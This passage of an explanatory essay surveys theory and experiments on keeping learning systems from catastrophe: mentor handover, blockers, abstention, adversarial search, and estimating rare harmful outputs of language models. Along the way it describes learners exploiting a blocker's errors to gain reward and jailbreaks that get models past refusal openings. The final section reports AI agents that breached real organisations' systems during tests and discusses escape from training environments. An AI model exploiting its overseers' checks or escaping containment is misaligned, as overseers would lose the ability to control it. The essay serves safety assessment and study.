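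Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the mentor would almost never cause some event, the learner is unlikely to cause it. The result doesn't assume a range for the losses, and they argue that events people never cause may be arbitrarily bad. But with the numbers above, the theorem gives no guarantee about an event over 100 million rounds unless the mentor's chance of causing it is below about e^(−10¹²). In practice, it covers only things the mentor would never do. A human driver's chance of a fatal crash is small, but far too large for the guarantee to apply.

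Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, lets the learner outperform its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The learner's average reward then approaches the best possible. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of states. The finite-state assumption is hard to meet in driving, where a car never encounters exactly the same street scene twice.

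*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents the newest approach, which makes the learner cautious by exaggerating how much it could lose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner assumes that a reward of −M is also possible, where M is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and, under this assumption, a great deal to lose. Whenever the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor.

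Suppose M is 1,000, the learner normally expects a reward of 0.9, and it thinks a disaster would bring −1,000 in every later round. It hands control to a mentor when even its best plan has more than about a 0.2% chance of immediate disaster. It also lets the mentor take over for a while at random times so that it can learn from what happens. By round 100 million, these random periods begin about once in every 464 rounds of acting alone. If the learner discounts the future by 1% per round, each one lasts about 307 rounds, so the mentor is still in control about 40% of the time.

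Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner matches its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the rounds. They also prove that simple kinds of unprecedented event happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. The bound in the first result contains M², so it weakens as M grows. With M = 1,000, the bound is trivial for at least 10²⁰ rounds.

The ideal learner cannot be computed, so a real one would need an approximate predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines whether a learner with such a predictor still hands over control at the right moments. An error of b in the predicted probabilities of future events can shift the predicted value by (M + 1)b. With M = 1,000, an error of 0.001 shifts it by about 1, enough to raise a value of −1.5 to about −0.5 and prevent the handover. The paper also warns that histories that matter for safety may be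 rare in the training data.

The table compares the conditions.

| Approach | What the mentor must do | What the learner needs | What the theory limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" | Give the right answer every time | A class that contains the right rule | The number of questions, with every other answer accurate |
| Cohen and colleagues | Follow one policy, possibly a random one | A list that contains that policy | Events that the mentor would almost never cause |
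| Kosoy | Act safely, and sometimes optimally | A finite list of possible worlds | Average regret against the best policy |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Follow one policy | A learnable class and a measure of similarity | The chance of catastrophe beyond the mentor's |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Know a safe action | A prior that includes the true world | Regret against the best mentor, and simple new events |

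### A human who blocks mistakes

A mentor can also watch the learner and veto its actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on Atari video games in 2017. As Ebtekar and Cohen describe the method, a human first blocks catastrophic actions, and the learner receives a negative reward for each attempt. An automatic blocker trained on the human's decisions then takes over.

A person supervised each learner for about four hours. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that were easy to recognise in Pong and Space Invaders, and the method prevented all of them without slowing learning. Penalties alone didn't work, because the learner eventually forgot what to avoid.

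Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The blocker made such losses rarer, but the learner found situations where the blocker was wrong. Because the learner searches for reward, it tends to find any such error that increases its reward.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the human labour needed to train a blocker, a model that learns to stop catastrophic actions, would become infeasible in more difficult environments. The human time required is roughly the number of examples the blocker needs, divided by how often they occur, times the length of a decision. Suppose a blocker for cars needs 100 examples of a fatal choice, and the car makes one every 100 million miles. Someone has to watch 10 billion miles of driving. At 30 mph that takes about 333 million hours, or about 167,000 people working full-time for a year.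 A car that is still learning to drive makes more fatal choices and provides examples faster, but those examples may not resemble the rare mistakes of a car that drives well.

This mentor also has a harder job than an adviser, because a blocker has to recognise every catastrophic action. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor, who gives advice, only has to know one safe action.

### Declining to act without a mentor

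A learner may have nobody to ask for help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information. Acting means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, whereas earlier work on abstention assumed bounded losses.

Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a typical one, where the existing policy is known to do well. They assume that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance and that situations are independent draws from one distribution.

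They first prove that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms always act in the first round because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution can't always keep regret low. Suppose every situation is at distance T. Acting might earn 1 each time, or it might lose about LT, and the learner can only find out which by acting. If it never acts, it may miss a reward in every round. Whatever it does, its worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T.

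Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region with radius ln T around the typical situation and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small boxes, so that situations in the same box have similar rewards.
3. It acts in each box until the results show that acting there does harm, and from then on it abstains in that box.

With n numbers describing each situation, the bound on regret over T rounds is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus the expected number of situations outside the region. For any fixed distribution, this bound grows more slowly than T. With two numbers per situation, 100 million rounds and the constants set to 1, the first term is about 6 billion, while a car that never moved would have a regret of at most 100 million. The first term doesn't fall below the parked car's maximum regret until T is about 10²⁰.

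Inside the trusted region, the learner acts before it finds out whether the action was a mistake, so safety depends on how bad a mistake there can be. With L = 1 and 100 million rounds, the radius is about 18, and one decision can lose at most about 18 units. But L = 1 also requires a fatal crash with a loss of 10 million to lie at least 10 million units from ordinary driving, and on a real street a child stepping off the kerb can make an ordinary scene deadly in a second. If L is a million instead, the trusted region can include losses of 18 million, and the car may have fatal crashes while it gathers evidence.

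Liaw and Plaut acknowledge several of these limits. The algorithm has to know L and the amount of noise, real situations drift over time, and rewards may jump. They also note that no error in their model is irreparable, because a large enough T makes up for any finite loss.

### Asking and stopping on the road

All these models assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. A car at 67 mph needs at least 90 metres to stop. If a person takes five seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car travels another 150 metres, so it must detect the problem at least 240 metres ahead. It therefore can't wait for advice about a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, but it can ask about slower decisions, such as whether to enter a flooded street or set off in snow.

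Asking for help also requires someone to be free to answer. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, makes one decision per mile and asks for help with 2% of those decisions. If each answer takes two minutes, the company needs about 83 people a day working eight-hour shifts. A snowstorm makes the roads unfamiliar to many cars at once. If 5,000 of them ask for help in the same ten minutes, the company needs 1,000 people on duty.

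A car that gets no answer has to abstain, but a moving car has no action that always earns exactly 0. Suppose it stops in the road once every 100 miles, and one in 100,000 of those stops causes a fatal crash. The stops alone would cause ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. Declining a trip before it begins is much safer, so an assessor should find out where and when the car abstains, as well as how often.

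The theorems compare the learner with the mentor as he behaves when asked for help. If the mentor is a passenger who has been reading for an hour, he may choose worse than he would while driving, and his driving record doesn't measure how well he chooses as a passenger. A mentor who answers the same question differently on different days violates Plaut, Zhu and Russell's assumption that he follows one fixed policy, although the model of Cohen and colleagues allows some randomness.

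Similarity is probably the hardest assumption to check. Suppose the two most different scenes a car could meet are 1 unit apart, and a wet road is 0.01 units from one covered in black ice. If repeating the mentor's wet-road manoeuvre on the ice raises the chance of a fatal crash by 50 percentage points, L must be at least 50, which multiplies the bounds on extra catastrophes by 50.

Plaut and colleagues answer this objection with a medical example. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray passes 3 mm, a good description of the images would put a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm spot. The learner doesn't have to construct that description, but it needs a reliable way to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. If the car's sensors produce the same data for ice and water, the distance between them is zero and the car will not ask for help.

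## Finding catastrophic behaviour before deployment

A car whose sensors can't tell black ice from water won't ask for help when it meets ice, but engineers can train the car on simulated ice before it drives on a real road. A crash in simulation harms nobody, and the car can learn from it to slow down for anything that looks like ice or water. The engineers then need a way to find the scenes in which the car would behave catastrophically, and a reason to believe they have found enough of them.

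### A judge and an adversary

In 2016 Christiano described a model of learning in which a judge can recognise catastrophic behaviour before deployment. The agent learns in episodes, such as car trips. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. The judge, who might be a quality analyst, can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic. Engineers can invent transcripts for the judge to assess, so training can begin before the first real trip. During a real trip there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

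Christiano measured a learner by its chance of failing and by the reward it earns if it doesn't. He compared the learner with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, so no amount of saved travel time can make up for a death.

With unlimited use of the judge, the engineers can make any competent online learner safe by following this procedure before every real episode:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the judge.
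2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the learner's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, let the learner act in the real world.

By step 3, no environment, including the real world, can make the learner cause a catastrophe. The search also ends, because a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. In the game with 1,024 evenly splitting policies, for example, the halving algorithm makes at most ten. The car makes those fatal choices only during the search.

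The search in step 1 becomes impractically slow as the number of features grows. If 40 yes-or-no features describe a street scene, a computer that checks a million scenes a second needs about 13 days to check every combination. With 100 features, it needs about three million times the age of the universe.

Christiano therefore suggested replacing the exhaustive search with adversarial training. A second learner, the adversary, acts as the environment and earns +1 when the agent does something catastrophic and −1 when it doesn't. Every catastrophe also goes into the agent's training data. The agent can start a real episode once the adversary has failed N times in a row.

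By the rule of three, 3,000 failures in a row put this adversary's chance of causing a catastrophe below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But an agent at that limit would have a 5% chance of passing each time it took the full 3,000-trial test, so an assessor should ask how many times it was tested. The limit also applies only to scenes that the adversary invents. Christiano could only hope that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. He thought the approach had serious problems and would not work by itself, but might work alongside other techniques.

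Defining the judge is also difficult. Christiano's model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One reader objected that this is impossible if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer program can. A simulated child could drop from a bridge in front of the car, and no policy could save her. Christiano wanted the judge to call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Judging decisions is harder than judging outcomes, especially when a powerful AI system does something disastrous that looks harmless. For such systems, he wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system being trained.

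### Guessing where the danger lies

In *Online Learning 2* (2016), Ryan Carey used an idea from Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, to calculate how good the adversary's guesses have to be. In this model, the learner first explores, in a simulator or under human review, and then picks one of K policies to deploy.

In each round, a policy earns a reward between 0 and b and has some probability C of causing a catastrophe. Its payoff is

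reward − C/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe that the designer accepts in exchange for one unit of ordinary reward. With τ = 10⁻⁹, a fatal crash counts as a billion units, so 1/τ plays the part of B. The learner has to find a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The ordinary method tries every policy on typical rounds, drops the worse half and repeats. An average of n payoffs with a range of B has an error of about B/√n, so reducing the error to ε takes about B²/ε² trials. Apart from a constant factor, the total is

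K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε².

Taylor's alternative is to look for catastrophes where they are likely to be. A policy's risk distribution gives the probability of each scene among that policy's catastrophes. If a policy kills only pedestrians who step out at dusk, its risk distribution puts all the probability on those scenes. The learner doesn't know this distribution, so it has to guess. Carey assumes that the guess contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every scene at least 1/a of its probability under the true risk distribution. If a = 1,000 and one scene accounts for all of a policy's crashes, the guess must give that scene a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

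The learner measures a policy's reward on a scene from ordinary traffic and its risk on a scene x from the guess. As in importance sampling for crash rates, it multiplies the risk by p(x)/q̂(x), where p(x) is the scene's probability in ordinary traffic and q̂(x) its probability under the guess. It then caps the penalty:

penalty = the smaller of a(ε + b) and p(x)C(x) / (q̂(x)τ).

The cap replaces 1/τ in the range of the payoffs, so the number of steps becomes

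K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ) / ε².

This formula doesn't contain τ. The table uses ten policies, b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a = 1,000, and sets the constant factors to 1.

| Risk tolerance τ | Steps with ordinary sampling | Steps with the guess | Highest possible risk of the chosen policy, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 3.6 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
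| 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁴³ | 3.6 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

If a round is a mile, the bound in the second row limits the chosen policy's rate of fatal crashes to about a ninth of the human rate. Achieving this bound takes about 800 billion times fewer steps than it would with ordinary sampling. Carey gives the speed-up as the ratio of the two ranges, but his formulas imply the square of that ratio.

### Why this cap doesn't hide deaths

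An earlier example showed that capping losses can make a dangerous policy look better than a careful one. Carey's proof that this doesn't happen here requires the grain-of-truth assumption and at least one policy on the list that carries no risk.

1. Because of the grain of truth, no single penalty, before capping, can be more than a times the policy's average penalty.
2. The risk-free policy has a payoff of at least 0. A policy with an average penalty of b + ε or more has a payoff of −ε or less, so the learner should reject it.
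3. If a policy's average penalty is below b + ε, none of its penalties reach the cap, so the cap doesn't affect the estimate.
4. If a policy's average penalty is higher, the cap may lower it, but never below b + ε. The learner still rejects the policy.

Suppose τ = 10⁻⁹ and a policy kills a pedestrian at dusk on one mile in 100 million. Its true average penalty is 10. The guess produces the dusk scene once in 1,000 samples, so the penalty on each dusk sample is 10,000 before capping. The cap reduces this to 1,100, which lowers the average to 1.1. The policy's reward is at most 1, so its payoff is still −0.1 or less. A policy that kills on one mile in ten billion gets a penalty of 100 when the scene appears. This is below the cap, so the average penalty is still correct, at 0.1.

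This protection disappears if the guess is worse than the designer believes. Suppose the dusk scene makes up only one in a million of the guessed scenes, but the designer still sets a to 1,000. Over the 3.6 billion steps, the learner records about 360 pedestrian deaths under this policy. It caps each penalty at 1,100, calculates an average of about 0.001, and may well deploy the policy. Setting a correctly, to one million, would have required 3.6 × 10¹⁵ steps.

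An assessor can partly check for this. If the guess is as good as the designer claims, then by step 1 a single penalty above the cap proves the policy is too dangerous. If such a policy passes anyway, the designer's value of *a* must be wrong. The check doesn't help when the guess leaves a scene out completely.

In the comments under *Online Learning 2*, Christiano asked whether a simpler test would be enough, in which the learner runs each policy on many scenes from the guess and rejects any policy that causes a catastrophe. The scenes in which a dangerous policy causes a catastrophe make up at least 1/a of the guess. With a = 1,000, such a policy therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 scenes without a catastrophe. This test takes far less work than 3.6 billion steps.

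Taylor agreed that the dependence on a² was almost certainly unnecessary and said they hadn't tried hard to reduce it. But she pointed out that their method trades off catastrophe against reward at a chosen rate, while the simple test requires zero risk. No human driver could pass the simple test, because it treats a risk of one in a trillion as strictly as a risk of one in a hundred.

Carey thought the assumptions would be very hard to meet. The guess must have a grain of truth for every policy and every scene, and the learner must know how often each scene occurs in deployment. He also doubted that exploration could always be kept separate from deployment. If an AI system can escape from its training simulation, failures during exploration can do real harm.

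### Choosing when to check

Later in 2016 Carey dropped the separate exploration phase and the fixed distribution of scenes. In this version of Taylor's idea, the learner faces an adversary and decides in every round whether to check for danger first.

1. The learner sets the probability of choosing each policy, and decides how likely it is to check if it chooses that one.
2. The adversary sees the policy probabilities and then sets every policy's reward and risk for the round.
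3. The learner draws a policy and flips a biased coin to decide whether to check.
4. If it checks, it sees the policy's reward and risk but earns nothing, and no harm can occur. If it doesn't check, the policy acts for real, and the learner never sees the payoff.

A car might check by handing the next mile to a human driver while a simulator plays out what the car would have done.

The learner caps the penalty C/τ at a number z and runs Exp3 on the results of its checks. To make the cap safe, it should check with probability C/(zτ), or every time if that exceeds 1. The cap only changes penalties larger than z, and in those cases the learner always checks and the policy never acts.

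C is not known in advance, so Carey gives the learner estimates of how often to check. The estimates must never be too low, and their total may exceed the ideal total by at most a factor of H. The learner also checks at a small base rate. With a base rate of T^(−1/6) and z = T^(1/6), both the regret and the number of checks are of order T^(5/6), with high probability. Neither depends on τ, which Carey imagined could be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

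When T is a trillion rounds, T^(5/6) is ten billion, or 1% of the rounds. The constants make the regret bound much larger. With ten policies, H = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, Carey's formulas give a bound of about 196 billion units, a fifth of the most any policy could earn. The learner checks during about 2% of the rounds.

A regret bound that doesn't depend on τ is much more useful than Hedge's, because lowering τ reduces the number of catastrophes it permits. Under Hedge's bound, a larger penalty for a crash doesn't change the number of crashes permitted. Here the best policy's total payoff is at least 0, because a risk-free policy exists, so the learner's total payoff is at most 196 billion units below 0. Since the learner can earn at most a trillion units of reward, its risks, divided by τ, add up to at most about 1.2 trillion. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, the expected number of catastrophes in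 a trillion rounds is at most about 0.00000001. With τ = 10⁻⁹ and one decision per mile, the bound permits up to 1,200 expected fatal crashes in a trillion miles, or 0.12 per 100 million miles.

Most of this safety comes from the estimates. With τ = 10⁻⁹, z is 100, so a warning system must trigger a check whenever the car's risk on the next mile is above one in ten million. Building a system this sensitive would be a large part of building a safe car. The system also can't overestimate the risk too much, because if its estimates are 50 times too high in total, the limit on checks rises to about 60% of the rounds.

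Carey acknowledged that the estimates would be very difficult to get and would probably require a lot of data labelled by people or in simulation. Many AI systems have a risk-free policy of doing nothing, but he noted that self-driving cars and spy drones don't. He also called his bounds loose and hoped to bring them closer to T^(2/3), which would be 0.01% of a trillion rounds.

### Adversarial training of language models

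Developers now use adversarial training on large language models. The adversary writes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's safety training, and the developers train the model to respond to it safely. Most of the harmful answers in this research wouldn't be catastrophic, but developers face the same problem of finding rare failures before users do.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) trains on something close to Taylor's risk distribution. It takes the natural distribution of prompts and answers and keeps only the pairs with harmful answers. It then concentrates on the prompts most likely to lead to such answers, because prompts that would almost never cause harm are a poor use of a limited training budget. This lowers average harm efficiently, but the training may miss a rare prompt that could cause a catastrophe.

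Other developers train both the main model and the adversary, as in Christiano's game. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a second model learns to produce the answers that the main model should avoid. Near the end of training, the second model still gave harmful answers to harmful prompts, while the main model had generally learned to refuse those prompts. On harmless prompts, the second model tended to write nonsense.

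*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can also learn the shortcut of opening every answer with a refusal, which looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. If an attacker gets the model past those opening words, it may be unable to stop. The paper proposes letting the model start unsafe answers under attack and training it to recover. A car that always brakes at the first sign of trouble could have a similar weakness, since it never practises recovering from a skid.

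Training a model to resist attacks may not require a large collection of them. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fewer than 100 statements about personality traits while an adversary altered its internal activations instead of its prompts. Attacks on this model succeeded about as often as attacks on models trained on more than 150,000 examples. Across six tests of harmful behaviour, its error rate was 2.6 times lower than a baseline's, although it had seen no harmful examples in training. That is a good result for ordinary safety, but if the baseline failed once in 100 requests, this model would still fail about once in 260.

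The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls adversarial training imperfect and says that modern AI systems "remain persistently vulnerable". It mentions one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers can look for whatever the training left out, so even a guess with a good grain of truth at release may lose it within weeks.

### Estimating how often a model fails

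Adversarial training doesn't measure how often a model still fails. The obvious way to estimate this is to ask the model the same question many times, since it picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
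|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing one answer per request would have missed most of these failures. Even 10,000 answers without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 300 failures a day at a million requests a day.

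To save samples, Angell and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations until harmful answers became more common, then reweighted the answers by their probability in the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

They also blended the original model into the adjusted one so that no answer had zero probability. This keeps the estimate right on average but guarantees very little about a, because if the original model supplies half of each word's probability, the chance of a 100-word answer can still fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The method also requires access to the model's internals and uses another language model to identify harmful answers.

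Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An assessor shouldn't rely on the lower figure, because no ordinary sample could confirm it and it applies only to one exact wording.

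In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present a method that doesn't need a guess. It uses the original model to write many answers at once. At intervals it copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drops some of the others, adjusting each answer's weight so that the estimate stays right on average. They tested it on a small story-writing model with a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story from a certain opening. Averaged over 40 runs, the best versions came within 1% to 4% of that figure, while two methods that use a guess were off by 10% and 35%.

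But estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability being estimated, and the best versions were only one to two times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Having no guess helped when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples. With another story opening, the errors of the two guess-based methods rose from between 3% and 8% to about 60%, and both estimates were too low. Those methods had searched for the old kind of story, so the guess no longer had a grain of truth. The best versions of the new method stayed within about 2%.

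These estimates apply to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ask how often a random prompt makes a model produce a particular word. They studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which include the human rate of fatal crashes per mile. One of their methods breaks a rare event into steps. If an activation has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of nine levels from the level before, it has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the last.

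Methods that searched for prompts often found none that produced the rarest words, so they estimated the probability as zero, the most dangerous possible error. An older method that works on the model's activations tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. The level-by-level method was closer on average, but its errors varied more from word to word. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best choice depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. For a catastrophe, underestimating is much worse. The models had only one, two or four layers, small enough to run each about 4.3 billion times and count how often each word appeared, though a one-in-a-billion event would still turn up only about four times.

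### Forecasting from a small test

A company that can test only 1,000 prompts may want to know how its model will behave over the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test prompt, then look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. In their data, −ln p for the worst prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

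Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p, where p is that chance, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each of the next two tenfold increases in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

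Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 in tests of dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The researchers forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that deployment would bring the same kinds of prompts as the test. Attackers can break this assumption by adapting their prompts to the model.

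### When exploration is not harmless

Both of Carey's models and the search in Christiano's model assume that exploration does no harm. Carey worried about systems escaping from their training simulation, which seemed remote in 2016. In 2026 the assumption failed in practice. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's August incident report described agents that had broken into another company's real systems during a test of their hacking abilities.

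The number of tests makes containment harder. If each of the 3.6 billion steps in Carey's first model had a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting the outside world, about four would be expected to do so. To bring the expected number down to one in 1,000, each step's chance would have to be below three in ten trillion. Concentrating on dangerous scenes could also make each escape worse, because the tests are designed to provoke the behaviour that would do the most harm outside.

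A simulated car can't control a real one unless somebody connects them, but an AI agent that can write programs and use a network may have a way out of its test environment that the testers don't know about. An assessor should therefore ask what physically separates the test from the outside world, and count any harm the agent could cause there as part of the loss from exploring.
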